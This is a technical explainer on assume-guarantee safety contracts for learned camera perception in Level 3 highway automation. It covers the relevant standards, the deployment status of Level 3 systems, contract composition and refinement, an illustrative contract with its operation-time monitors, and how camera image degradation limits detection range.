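# Safety contracts for learned perception in highway automation: assumptions, guarantees and operation-time monitors

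## Highway automation at Level 3 and its learned perception

Highway automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car on a motorway without continuous input from the driver. It depends on perception software, which uses cameras and other sensors to work out where the lanes run and which vehicles are in them. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which developers train on labelled images instead of writing out rules. A safety contract is one way to specify such a network. It pairs assumptions about the environment, the inputs or the hardware with guarantees about the network's output that hold whenever the assumptions are true, and it covers only what affects safety.

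An example contract might require a camera-based network to report a stationary car in the lane from 150 m away while the vehicle drives at 130 km/h. These numbers are illustrative. At that speed the vehicle covers 36 m every second, so it would reach the stationary car in a little over four seconds.

### Who drives and who watches

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere), a scale that regulators and carmakers use. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* explains that the driver remains responsible throughout, and a camera in the cabin checks the driver's attention. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road. California's motor vehicle department described a Level 3 system as one that performs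 the driving under certain conditions while the driver stays behind the wheel to take over when prompted (California DMV, 2023). In the meantime, German law lets the driver watch television, read a newspaper or work, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). In the Chinese pilot scheme described in People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, drivers may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt.

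The driver has to take over when the automation issues a request to do so, called a transition demand. Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021), in *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, the guidelines of a European research project with 13 carmakers, expect a Level 3 driver to be available to take over at any time, given sufficient lead time. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. In Mercedes-Benz's version, the car brakes to a controlled standstill with the hazard lights on.

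Suppose the network misses the stationary car. At Level 2, an attentive driver sees it and brakes, so the miss is only a nuisance. At Level 3, the driver may be busy with e-mail, and the car ahead will not trigger a transition demand because the automation has not detected it. Even if a demand came at 150 m, four seconds would be very little time for the driver to look up, understand the scene and brake. A perception error that the driver would have corrected at Level 2 therefore directly affects how the vehicle moves.

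BMW offered a Level 2 motorway assistant that worked up to 130 km/h with the driver watching the road, and a Level 3 system that worked without a watching driver but only up to 60 km/h. BMW Group does not give a reason for the difference, but braking distance accounts for some of it. At equal deceleration, a car needs about 4.7 times as much distance to brake to a stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h.

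### From the camera image to the brakes

Engineers usually divide the driving task into four steps, each of which works on the output of the one before. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) record raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of lanes and objects. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and the steering, motor and brakes carry out the plan. If perception leaves a stationary car off the list, a planner that relies only on the list receives the same input as it would for an empty lane.

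The learned part is mostly in the second step. The network receives each camera frame as a grid of pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A distant car covers few of these pixels. In an image 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a car 1.8 m wide at 150 m spans about 40 pixels, roughly one per cent of the width. A classifier takes an image, or part of one, and outputs a score for each class it has learned, such as car, pedestrian or road sign. The scores add up to one. A detector takes the whole frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Ordinary training does not ensure that answers with a score of 0.83 are correct 83 per cent of the time.

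The scores are also unsteady. Simon Burton, then a safety expert at the supplier Bosch, gave an example in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). A network rates part of a frame as 83 per cent pedestrian, then rates the same object as 26 per cent pedestrian and 67 per cent road sign in the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye. One bad frame need not matter, because a camera that takes 30 frames a second moves only 1.2 m between frames at 130 km/h, and later processing can bridge that gap. But thirty bad frames in a row use up 36 of the 150 m.

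Downstream software typically accepts only detections that score above a threshold, and the developers' choice of threshold affects two kinds of error. A false negative is a relevant object that the perception function fails to report. Under the example contract, a missed car in the lane counts, but one on the opposite carriageway does not. A false positive is a report of an object that is not there. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, which are also dangerous on a motorway because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind.

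A functional insufficiency is a performance limit that can cause harm even when every part works as built. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the driving scene that turns that limit into a hazardous output. For example, if the network handles low contrast poorly, that insufficiency may stay hidden for months until a low sun behind the stationary car, the triggering condition, leads to a false negative. Burton traces such limits to developers' incomplete understanding of the environment, subtle differences between training and use, too few examples of critical situations, and the complexity of the possible inputs.

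His vehicle-level remedy is to run different kinds of sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that one path covers the weaknesses of another, and to add plausibility checks (a pedestrian in the middle of the image should not vanish within milliseconds). Mercedes-Benz followed the same reasoning and called lidar essential for Level 3. This redundancy reduces reliance on the camera network, but it only works if the engineers know where each path fails, so a contract for the camera network has to state where that network fails.

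### A restricted domain and a way out of it

Every Level 3 system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, speed, weather and light in which the automation is designed to work. For example, the California permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot allows the system to operate on highways in daylight at up to 40 mph. It excludes city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any weather that the company finds impairs the system.

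*Assuring the Safety of Highly Automated Driving* (Burton and Hawkins, 2020) bases its assurance strategy for a Level 3 "highway chauffeur" on such a domain. An assurance strategy is a plan for arguing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In this case, the strategy is to restrict the ODD, detect its boundaries, and hand over control safely when the vehicle reaches one.

The restriction makes the perception task smaller. A motorway with separated carriageways has no junctions, hardly any pedestrians and little oncoming traffic, and nobody has to collect test data for scenes outside the domain. But the restriction only protects people if the vehicle detects that it is about to leave the domain. The end of the motorway is easy to anticipate because it is on the map, so the automation can issue its transition demand well ahead. Rain, fog and glare are harder to detect because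 they degrade the sensors the vehicle uses to detect them. The handover also has to work under those conditions. Cao and colleagues point out that a minimum risk manoeuvre becomes relevant just when the automation has reached its limits, so some of the information it normally uses is likely to be missing.

The strategy works best against conditions that were listed in advance. It helps less when the network fails inside the ODD, for example on a dry road in good light, because a stationary car has an odd shape or carries an unusual load. Boundary detection cannot catch this failure because the vehicle is still within the ODD. A contract for the network therefore needs more specific assumptions than the ODD, which describes roads and weather for the whole vehicle, and a guarantee that holds under those assumptions.

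### Three standards for three sources of harm

ISO 26262 addresses the functional safety of road vehicles when their electrical and electronic systems have faults, from development to decommissioning. Its second edition dates from 2018. In the approach Cao and colleagues quote from the standard, engineers assess the risk of each hazard and assign it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines which of the standard's requirements apply. In the example contract, ISO 26262 covers a broken camera cable, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error in the code that runs the network.

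ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It applies, for example, when an intact camera and a correctly programmed computer fail to detect a stationary car against a low sun. The term "triggering conditions" comes from this standard. Developers following it search for triggering conditions, reduce their effect, and show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, a level of risk that may not be exceeded.

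Neither standard was designed for components that learn from data, and in 2018 Burton wrote that no standard existed for developing safe machine learning functions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses that gap for road vehicles. It builds on the other two standards and adds material specific to AI: safety requirements for the learned component, the choice and quality of training data, testing, the safety argument, and monitoring after release. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard and with less consensus.

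### Level 3 cars in 2025 and 2026

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, and left it out of the facelifted S-Class and EQS in 2026. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reported that BMW dropped its rival system from the facelifted 7 Series after about two years on sale. China, by contrast, approved its first two Level 3 models, a BAIC Arcfox and a Changan, in December 2025. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* gives their limits.

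| System | Top speed at Level 3 | Road, weather and light | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Motorways, under set conditions | Absent from the facelifted S-Class and EQS | Auto.cz |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, California | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Designated highways; daylight; no heavy rain, heavy fog or roadworks | Absent from the new S-Class in the US | California DMV; Auto.cz |
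| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany | 60 km/h | Divided motorways, also in the dark; no roadworks or toll plazas, nor rainy or wintry conditions below 3 °C | Dropped from the 7 Series in 2026 | BMW Group; BMWBLOG |
| BAIC Arcfox Alpha S, Beijing | 80 km/h | Three designated routes; stable network and satellite positioning | Approved December 2025 | People's Daily Online; UA.News |
| Changan sedan, Chongqing | 50 km/h | Designated expressways | Approved December 2025 | UA.News |

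All five stay well below 130 km/h, the speed in the example contract and the legal maximum for Level 3 in Germany. Mercedes-Benz said in 2024 that it wanted to reach that speed by the end of the decade.

Both German makers blame weak demand. BMW told reporters that demand never reached a profitable level, though Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported in November that development continues. Mercedes-Benz also cited high cost, but its system had technical limits too. According to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, the old computer lacked the capacity to go even 5 km/h above 95 km/h. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, adds that Mercedes-Benz lost its lidar supplier when it ended its contract with Luminar, which later declared bankruptcy. In the United States, WardsAuto reports,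 the company also had to deal with state-by-state certification. The weak demand reflects a difficulty with Burton and Hawkins's strategy, since the narrow domain that makes a Level 3 system easier to assure also gives customers few occasions to use it.

Reports differ on whether Mercedes-Benz will return to Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* interprets recent remarks by the technology chief, Jörg Burzer, as a plan to skip to Level 4, where nobody has to supervise within the ODD. Auto.cz disagrees, and its evidence is better. The company's head of driver assistance said in June that it was not giving up Level 3, and a successor that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather is in development, though it has no date.

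American carmakers aim to introduce Level 3 systems in 2028. *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (TimesLIVE, 2026), a Reuters report, says that Ford has announced a Level 3 system with lidar for certain highways, and that Stellantis shelved its own programme over cost, technology and doubts about demand. General Motors will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and has set no date for its other models, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

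China is moving toward Level 3 at higher speeds, but so far only in tests. BYD obtained a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and wants to deliver cars in the second half of 2027. Changan has announced mass production for the same year, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026). It is less clear whether private buyers can get a Level 3 car today. UA.News describes the two approvals of December 2025 as approvals for sale, but *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026) reports that both cars run only in the fleets of designated operators. The latter is a machine-generated digest and so a weak source.

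Chinese rules adopted in June 2025 make the carmaker primarily responsible for an accident while the automation is active, and the driver liable only for ignoring a transition demand, as City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* reports. Gong Min, who heads research on Chinese carmakers at UBS, expects disputes over whether the specified operating conditions held at the moment of the accident, because he thinks liability will depend entirely on that.

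## How a safety contract is written

A safety contract sets out in advance the operating conditions for one component, in terms that can be checked against sensor data or a log. Without such a record, nobody can settle a dispute about the conditions at the moment of an accident. The idea predates its use for neural networks. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general theory of contracts for embedded systems (the computers inside machines such as cars and aircraft) that separates a component's assumptions from its guarantees. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) recommends contracts for each functional component of an automated car, including those that learn from data.

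### Correct components and correct environments

A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of possible behaviours in which the assumptions hold and G is the set in which the guarantees hold. A behaviour is a complete record of a drive, consisting of the scene, the camera frames and the list of objects that perception outputs.

The contract gives separate tests for the component and its environment. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta define a component as a correct implementation if "A implies G" (the assumption implies the guarantee) is true of every behaviour it can produce, and an environment as correct if A is true of every behaviour it can produce. For a camera network, the environment is everything outside the network, including the road, the weather, the lens, the cable, the computer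 and the rest of the software. If the contract assumes there is no thick fog, and the network misses a stationary car in thick fog, the environment is incorrect but the network may still be correct.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the contract as a single condition, which he takes from a paper he wrote with colleagues in 2019:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

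The contract requires that, for every input i in the set I of possible inputs, if the assumptions hold for i, then the guarantees G hold for i and the output M(i). M is the trained network together with the software that processes its raw output. M can therefore meet the condition even if the network misses a car in one frame, provided that later processing fills in the missing detection. G depends on the input as well as the output because the same output can be right or wrong. For example, an empty object list is correct on an empty road but dangerous behind a broken-down car.

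In the example contract, an input has to be a whole approach to a stationary car, because a single image cannot show whether the network reported the car early enough. The input consists of all the frames the camera records as the distance shrinks, along with the state of the road, camera and computer at the time.

### What happens when an assumption is false

An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so only one of the four true/false combinations for the example contract is a breach.

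| Assumptions | Stationary car ahead | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| True (clear day) | Reported from 150 m | Fulfilled |
| True (clear day) | Missed | Broken |
| False (thick fog) | Reported from 150 m | Fulfilled |
| False (thick fog) | Missed | Fulfilled |

When fog violates the contract's assumptions, the network fulfils the contract whatever it outputs. Even an unplugged camera fulfils a contract whose assumptions never hold. Contract theory makes this explicit in a contract's saturated form, which is equivalent to the original. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) obtains this form by replacing the guarantees G with G ∪ ¬A, which also permits every behaviour outside the assumptions A.

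Suppose the assumptions hold for 90 per cent of a one-hour drive at 130 km/h. In the other six minutes the car covers 13 km, over which the contract guarantees nothing. The condition also gives the car no way to detect when an assumption fails. The car therefore needs an operation-time monitor, which checks during the drive whether an assumption still holds. Burton acknowledges that developers need a further argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, but his paper does not develop one.

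Trivial satisfaction also tempts suppliers to add assumptions instead of improving their networks. A supplier whose network does badly on dark cars can add the assumption that the car ahead is not dark. The network then fulfils the contract, and the guarantee is unchanged. The only way to catch this is to check how the contract fits with the car's other contracts.

### Fitting contracts together

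Perception has a contract, C₁, and the controller, meaning the planner and the brakes together, has a contract, C₂. The controller guarantees that the vehicle stops before it hits a stationary car, assuming that every stationary car in the lane appears on the object list in time. This assumption depends on perception rather than on the road or the weather, and perception guarantees it in C₁. In the language of contracts, the guarantee of one component discharges the assumption of the next.

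The standard rule for combining two saturated contracts into one contract (A, G) is:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both G₁ and G₂ hold. For the combined assumption, the environment should satisfy A₁ and A₂, but *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) points out that one contract may already guarantee part of what the other assumes. The environment does not have to satisfy that part, because the combined assumption includes the term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), which covers every behaviour in which at least one guarantee fails.

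Suppose that perception leaves a stationary car off the list on a clear day. This violates the controller's assumption, but it also violates perception's guarantee, so the environment doesn't have to prevent it. In thick fog, the same omission still violates the controller's assumption but not perception's contract, because the saturated guarantee permits anything in fog. The combined assumption therefore excludes thick fog. The gap in the perception contract becomes a restriction in the contract for the whole vehicle, and somebody has to address it at that level.

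Engineers often work in the opposite direction, from a contract C = (A, G) for the whole vehicle down to contracts for its parts. For that case, Goyal and colleagues use two kinds of check. Let N stand for the implication "A implies G" of the vehicle contract, and N₁ and N₂ for the same implication in the contracts of perception and the controller. The engineers then have to prove:

N₁ ∧ N₂ ⇒ N

A ∧ N₂ ⇒ A₁ and A ∧ N₁ ⇒ A₂

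The upper line means that the vehicle fulfils its contract if both parts fulfil theirs. The lower line means that each part's assumptions follow from the vehicle's assumptions and the other part's contract.

A supplier's extra assumptions show up in the lower line. Suppose the ODD permits automated driving in daylight, while the perception contract assumes that no low sun shines into the camera. Daylight includes low sun, so A does not imply A₁, and the proof fails however good the network and the brakes are. The carmaker can exclude the hours of low sun from the ODD or improve the network until it no longer needs the assumption. It can also add a monitor that detects the glare and starts the deactivation, but then the guarantee for the whole vehicle has to change to say that the vehicle either stops before the obstacle or ends automated driving safely beforehand.

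### Replacing a component

When a supplier delivers a new network with its own contract, the carmaker wants to know whether it can replace the old one without a new analysis of the whole vehicle. The condition for this is called refinement. A contract C₂ = (A₂, G₂) refines C₁ = (A₁, G₁) if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) describes the new contract as one that "assumes less and guarantees more". The symbols can look reversed at first, because assuming less means accepting a larger set of situations, and guaranteeing more means permitting a smaller set of outcomes. Goyal and colleagues print the relation the wrong way round in one of their definitions, although the proof conditions above, which they use in practice, are correct.

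Suppose the old network's contract assumes 300 m of visibility and guarantees that the network reports a stationary car from 150 m. A new contract that assumes only 250 m of visibility and guarantees a report from 170 m refines the old one. A contract that guarantees a report from 200 m, but only on dry roads, does not refine it even though the range is longer, because it guarantees nothing on wet roads, where the old contract still applied.

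The comparison only works if both contracts are in saturated form. For example, the old contract might guarantee 150 m and cover only daylight, while the new one keeps the 150 m by day and adds a range of 100 m at night. The old contract allows the network to do anything at night. Saturation adds all those night-time behaviours to G₁, so the new contract passes the test. Without saturation it would fail, because a report from 100 m falls short of the 150 m in G₁.

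### From training data to a requirement

In a sense, training data already specify a network. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the labelled examples as interpolation points. Developers set the desired output at each point, and training tries to fit a function through them. But the trained network may fail to reproduce even these points, and a slight change to an image may completely change the network's output. Rueß and Burton therefore want requirements that go beyond the data.

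They add that such a requirement uses two vocabularies. The precondition describes the environment ("a car is standing in the lane 150 m ahead"), while the postcondition describes the model of the scene that perception builds ("the list contains an entry of class car at 150 m"). A contract has to connect the two, including by specifying how far the reported position may differ from the real one.

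In 2017, Burton and colleagues proposed a template for a safety contract for a network that detects people. It leaves four values open. X1 is the distance at which the network must be able to locate a person, X2 is the sideways accuracy of the reported position, and X3 and X4 are the rates of false negatives and false positives. All four may vary with the vehicle's speed or the time left before a collision. The sensor's range and resolution limit X1 and X2, as does the width of the smallest relevant object, such as an infant's legs. Developers can adjust X3 and X4 through training, evaluation settings such as thresholds, or measures elsewhere in the vehicle, such as combining the camera with other sensors.

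Burton and colleagues sort the assumptions into three types:

- **A1** concerns the environment in which the vehicle operates, such as which objects occur there and how often.
- **A2** concerns the inputs to the network. An example is that the camera's resolution is sufficient to detect persons from 100 m with the required accuracy.
- **A3** concerns the potential of machine learning, namely that the chosen kind of network can meet the requirements with the right settings and training data.

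Not all of these assumptions fit Burton's later condition. A(i) has to be true or false for a single input, but the frequency of objects in A1 is a property of many drives taken together. That frequency matters for the probabilistic form of the contract, which replaces "for every input" with a minimum probability. A3 should not be an assumption, because a contract that assumes the network is capable of its task comes close to assuming what it guarantees. The developers have to show that capability with evidence.

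The example for A2 has a milder form of the same problem, because "sufficient resolution" only means enough resolution for the detection to succeed. A usable assumption needs a limit that an engineer can measure without running the network, such as a minimum width of about 40 pixels, which a car 1.8 m wide covers at 150 m.

The guarantee must be similarly precise. Burton points out that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the network must detect one, or how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. He groups guarantees into four categories: the task itself, accuracy on that task, robustness against small changes in the input, and the reliability of the network's confidence scores.

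One published contract for highway perception, which Goyal and colleagues tested in a driving simulator, allows a position error of up to 2 m along the road and sets the assumptions to "true". This means the contract can't be satisfied trivially by an assumption being false, but the network has to stay within 2 m in any weather.

### Contracts with the computer

The contracts so far connect components that pass data to each other. The network also depends on the computer that runs it, because a faulty computer can make even a correct network miss a car. Burton and Hawkins (2020) cover this dependence with a contract for the vehicle computer.

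In the example, the computer's contract might assume that the network needs at most 4 GB of memory and 60 ms of computing time per frame, and that the cooling system keeps the processor below 95 °C (all numbers are illustrative). In return, it would guarantee a result within 100 ms of each frame and an alarm for every memory error that the computer cannot correct. The network's contract would list these two guarantees among its assumptions. The network must also meet the assumptions in the computer's contract, so a larger network that needs 90 ms per frame would break the 60 ms assumption.

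Contracts between components and contracts with hardware differ in how far a failure spreads. When the camera delivers poor images, the camera network performs worse, but a radar and its software continue to work. A failing computer can affect every program that runs on it, including the planner and the monitors, so a monitor for the computer should not depend entirely on that computer. The contracts also need different evidence, because suppliers can support a guarantee about memory errors with the established methods of ISO 26262, but a guarantee about undetected cars needs other evidence.

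In principle, this separation allows a carmaker to change the computer and keep the network, provided that the new computer's contract refines the old one. However, Burton and colleagues caution that a network can be sensitive to subtle differences between the platform it was trained on and the one it runs on, for example in how earlier software filters the images. The contract would therefore also have to specify the image processing and the number format used in the calculation, or the carmaker would have to repeat the tests.

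### Where the 150 m come from

The required range in the example contract follows from the vehicle's stopping distance. All numbers are illustrative. The vehicle drives at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). Its brakes take full effect one second after the camera records the stationary car, and it then decelerates at 6 m/s².

- Distance during the delay: 36.1 m/s × 1 s ≈ 36 m
- Braking distance: v² / 2a = 36.1² / (2 × 6) ≈ 109 m
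- Total: 36 m + 109 m = 145 m

Rounding up to 150 m leaves a margin of 5 m, which the vehicle covers in 0.14 s. That margin has to absorb any error in the reported distance. If perception may overestimate the distance by up to 5 m, the planner has to subtract 5 m from every value it receives, which leaves no margin for other errors.

The required range depends heavily on the assumed delay, deceleration and speed. With a delay of 1.2 s, it is 152 m, slightly more than the contract provides. With a deceleration of 5 m/s², it is 167 m. The simulator study by Goyal and colleagues uses a maximum deceleration of 4.6 m/s², roughly estimated from the literature, which would raise the required range to 178 m. Speed has an even larger effect. At 60 km/h, the limit of BMW's discontinued system, the stopping distance under the original assumptions is only 40 m.

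The engineers must then divide the one second among the components. In the example, the camera and the computer use 0.1 s, and perception takes another 0.4 s (12 frames) to confirm that the object is real. The planner needs 0.1 s, and the brakes need 0.4 s to build up full pressure. The second begins when the car is 150 m away, so the car must appear on the object list half a second later, when it is 132 m away.

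### The example contract line by line

Each assumption in the table has a measurable limit, a monitor and an owner, meaning the team or company responsible for it. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Assumption | Measurable limit | Owner | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with separate carriageways, no roadworks | Carmaker's ODD team | Position on a digital map, detection of roadworks signs |
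| Speed | At most 130 km/h | Planner team | Wheel-speed sensors |
| Clear view | No crest, bend or vehicle hides the lane within 150 m | Planner team | Map data, radar distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Light | Daylight of at least 1,000 lux | Carmaker's ODD team | Light sensor |
| Camera geometry | At least 22 pixels per metre of object width at 150 m; mounting height within 2 cm of the design value | Camera supplier for the pixels, carmaker for the mounting | Calibration against the lane markings |
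| Image quality | Separate limits for blur, contrast and glare | Camera supplier | Check of every frame |
| Frame supply | 30 frames per second, at most one lost in any second | Camera supplier | Frame counter and time stamps |
| Computer | Result within 100 ms, no uncorrected memory error | Computer supplier | Timer that raises an alarm for late results, memory error detection |
| Software | Network identical to the tested version | Carmaker's release team | Checksum at every start |

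The contract includes the mounting height because, as Burton and colleagues warn, a network can come to depend on details such as a particular lens or installation height, and this dependence may only become apparent after a carmaker reuses the network in another car model.

When all the assumptions hold, perception guarantees the following for every stationary car that has at least half its width in the vehicle's lane:

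1. The car appears on the object list within 0.5 s of the moment when it is 150 m away.
2. It stays on the list until the vehicle has stopped or left the lane, with gaps of at most three frames in a row.
3. The reported distance exceeds the true distance by at most 5 m, and the lateral position is off by at most 0.3 m.
4. Camera noise within the supplier's specification does not change any of these results.

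Two further guarantees apply to the object list as a whole. The list contains no stationary car where the lane is empty, and about 80 per cent of detections with a confidence score of 0.8 are correct. The 80 per cent figure comes from Burton's illustration, and testers can check this second guarantee only over many detections.

The table omits road grip, although the 150 m figure depends on it. Grip belongs in the controller's contract because it affects braking, not detection. If the perception contract assumed a deceleration of 6 m/s², an icy road would violate that assumption, and the network could miss a car in perfect visibility without breaking its contract.

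The owners have different kinds of responsibility. A camera supplier can build a camera that delivers 22 pixels per metre and test it before delivery. No component can guarantee environmental conditions such as daylight, so the ODD team can only ensure that the automation does not start in poor light and that a monitor detects fading light early enough for a safe deactivation.

The assumption of a clear view is the most restrictive in the contract. A vehicle that follows another at 130 km/h with a gap of two seconds is 72 m behind it, so the vehicle ahead can hide a stationary car well inside the contract's 150 m range. If the vehicle ahead changes lanes at the last moment, the network detects the stationary car far too late, yet the contract is still met. The assumption fails in ordinary motorway traffic, even on a dry road in good light, and a monitor that ended automated driving every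 time would make the system useless. The carmaker therefore needs a second contract for driving behind other vehicles, with a shorter range and either a lower speed or a larger gap. With the same delay and braking, a vehicle can stop within 72 m only from about 86 km/h or less.

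## Assumptions about the camera image

The image-quality row of the example contract requires limits on blur, contrast and glare but gives no values. Engineers cannot copy the values from a camera's data sheet because the right values depend on the network. The network's measured performance holds only for images like those the developers tested it on, so the contract has to describe those images and assume that the camera keeps delivering similar ones.

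Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask for something similar in medicine. Developers of a network that reads X-rays have to define which types of machine and which configurations it may be used with, because it may perform differently with others. In a car, the equivalent of the X-ray machine is the whole path from the windscreen to the network. Developers typically record training images with a small fleet of test cars, but the carmaker installs the network in far more cars, and each windscreen bends light differently.

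In *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024) trained a network to label every pixel of a road scene and simulated many windscreens by blurring its images. The network performed best at the average blur of its training images and slightly worse with perfect optics. A sharper camera can therefore reduce performance, and an assumption about sharpness may need an upper limit as well as a lower one. The optical quality of public driving datasets is unknown, as *Measuring Natural Scenes SFR of Automotive Fisheye Cameras* (2024) points out, which is a further problem for developers who train on them.

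### How images degrade

| Degradation | Physical cause | Typical perception error | Measurable quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | Coarse sensor, or software that shrinks the frame to save computing time | Late detection of distant cars | Pixels per metre of object width |
| Poor focus | Heat, cold or ageing moves the lens relative to the sensor | Missed small objects, imprecise box edges | Contrast of fine stripes |
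| Wrong exposure | Too long: motion blur, white areas. Too short: noise | Missed dark cars | Exposure time, share of fully white or black pixels |
| Glare | Sunlight or headlights scatter in the glass and the lens | Missed cars near the light source, false positives from reflections | Stray light in a test image |
| Dirt | Mud, dust or insects cover part of the view | Missed cars behind the covered area | Covered share of the image |
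| Water | Drops bend the light, ice and snow block it | Detections that come and go, wrong class | Blurred share of the image |
| Windscreen optics | Uneven curvature and thickness | Wrong class with a high confidence score | Distortion of the light wave |
| Misalignment | A knock, a repair or heat changes the camera's angle | Wrong distance or wrong lane | Angle in hundredths of a degree |
| Late frames | Overloaded computer or data link | Correct objects at outdated positions | Age of the frame in milliseconds |
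| Changed lens | New supplier or new car model | Wrong size and distance, unfamiliar blur | Focal length, distortion, sharpness |
| Changed mounting height | New car model, heavy load, different tyres | Wrong distance | Height in centimetres |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts such faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. In this scheme, the origin determines which standard applies (ISO 26262 for a loose lens, ISO 21448 for a wet one), but the network receives a blurred image either way. A contract can therefore set one limit on blur for all causes, as long as the tests cover the different forms of blur.

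According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of railway research, raindrops on the lens put parts of the image out of focus, condensation adds shadows and distortion, and snow or ice can blind the camera completely. The average sharpness of the whole frame can look acceptable even when a single drop covers the 40 pixels that show a stationary car.

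Motion blur depends on the exposure time and on how fast the scene moves across the sensor. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing camera-based localisation, computes it from the vehicle's speed and the exposure time, assuming pure forward motion. For the example contract, this assumption leaves out the main risk, which is vibration. At 130 km/h and an exposure of 10 ms, the vehicle moves 0.36 m, which changes the width of a car 150 m ahead by only a tenth of a pixel. But if a bump makes the vehicle pitch at 5 degrees per second, the same exposure blurs the car vertically over about three pixels. A limit on exposure time therefore has to account for vibration, and a test that simulates only forward motion would not show this blur.

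Errors in the camera's alignment or mounting height change which point on the road each pixel shows, even though the image stays sharp. Suppose perception estimates the distance to the car ahead by locating where its tyres touch the road in the image. For a camera 1.30 m above the road, with the resolution used in the example, that point is about 29 pixels below the horizon when the car is 150 m away. If the camera is 5 cm lower than the software assumes, the estimate becomes 156 m, which breaks the guarantee that the reported distance exceeds the true one by at most 5 m. At the contract's limit of 2 cm, the estimate is 2.3 m too high.

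The camera's angle matters far more. If the camera points a tenth of a degree further down than the software assumes, the car appears almost six pixels too high and the estimate rises to 188 m. The contract's row on camera geometry limits the height but not the angle, so it needs a limit on the angle too. Braking tilts the vehicle by more than a tenth of a degree, so the software also has to correct the angle continuously or take the distance from another sensor, such as radar.

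A late frame causes a similar error. The vehicle covers 3.6 m in 100 ms, so a frame that old shows the stationary car 3.6 m too far away. The planner can correct for this if the timestamp is right.

### From "good camera quality" to 40 pixels

The simplest limit concerns size in the image. In a pinhole model, light travels in straight lines through a single point and falls on a flat sensor behind it. For an image W pixels wide with a field of view θ, the focal length in pixels is:

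f = (W / 2) / tan(θ / 2) = 1,920 / tan 30° ≈ 3,326

An object of width w at distance d then covers:

n = f × w / d = 3,326 × 1.8 / 150 ≈ 40 pixels

Dividing the 60 degrees evenly among the 3,840 pixels would give 44 pixels, which is too many because pixels in the middle of a flat sensor cover a larger angle than those at the edge. A real lens also departs from the pinhole model, so the camera supplier should measure the value in the part of the image where distant cars appear.

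The calculation gives 22.2 pixels per metre at 150 m, just above the contract's minimum of 22. At that distance the car is 40 pixels wide, and whether that is enough depends on the network. If tests showed that the network reliably finds cars at least 30 pixels wide in sharp images (an illustrative number), the car would have a margin of ten pixels.

Halving the resolution removes this margin. The car covers 20 pixels at 150 m and reaches 30 only at 100 m. With the delay and braking assumed for the example contract, a vehicle can stop within 100 m from about 105 km/h, so the cheaper camera would lower the top speed by 25 km/h. The same loss occurs if the camera delivers 3,840 pixels and the software shrinks each frame to 1,920 before passing it to the network. The limit therefore has to apply to the image the network receives.

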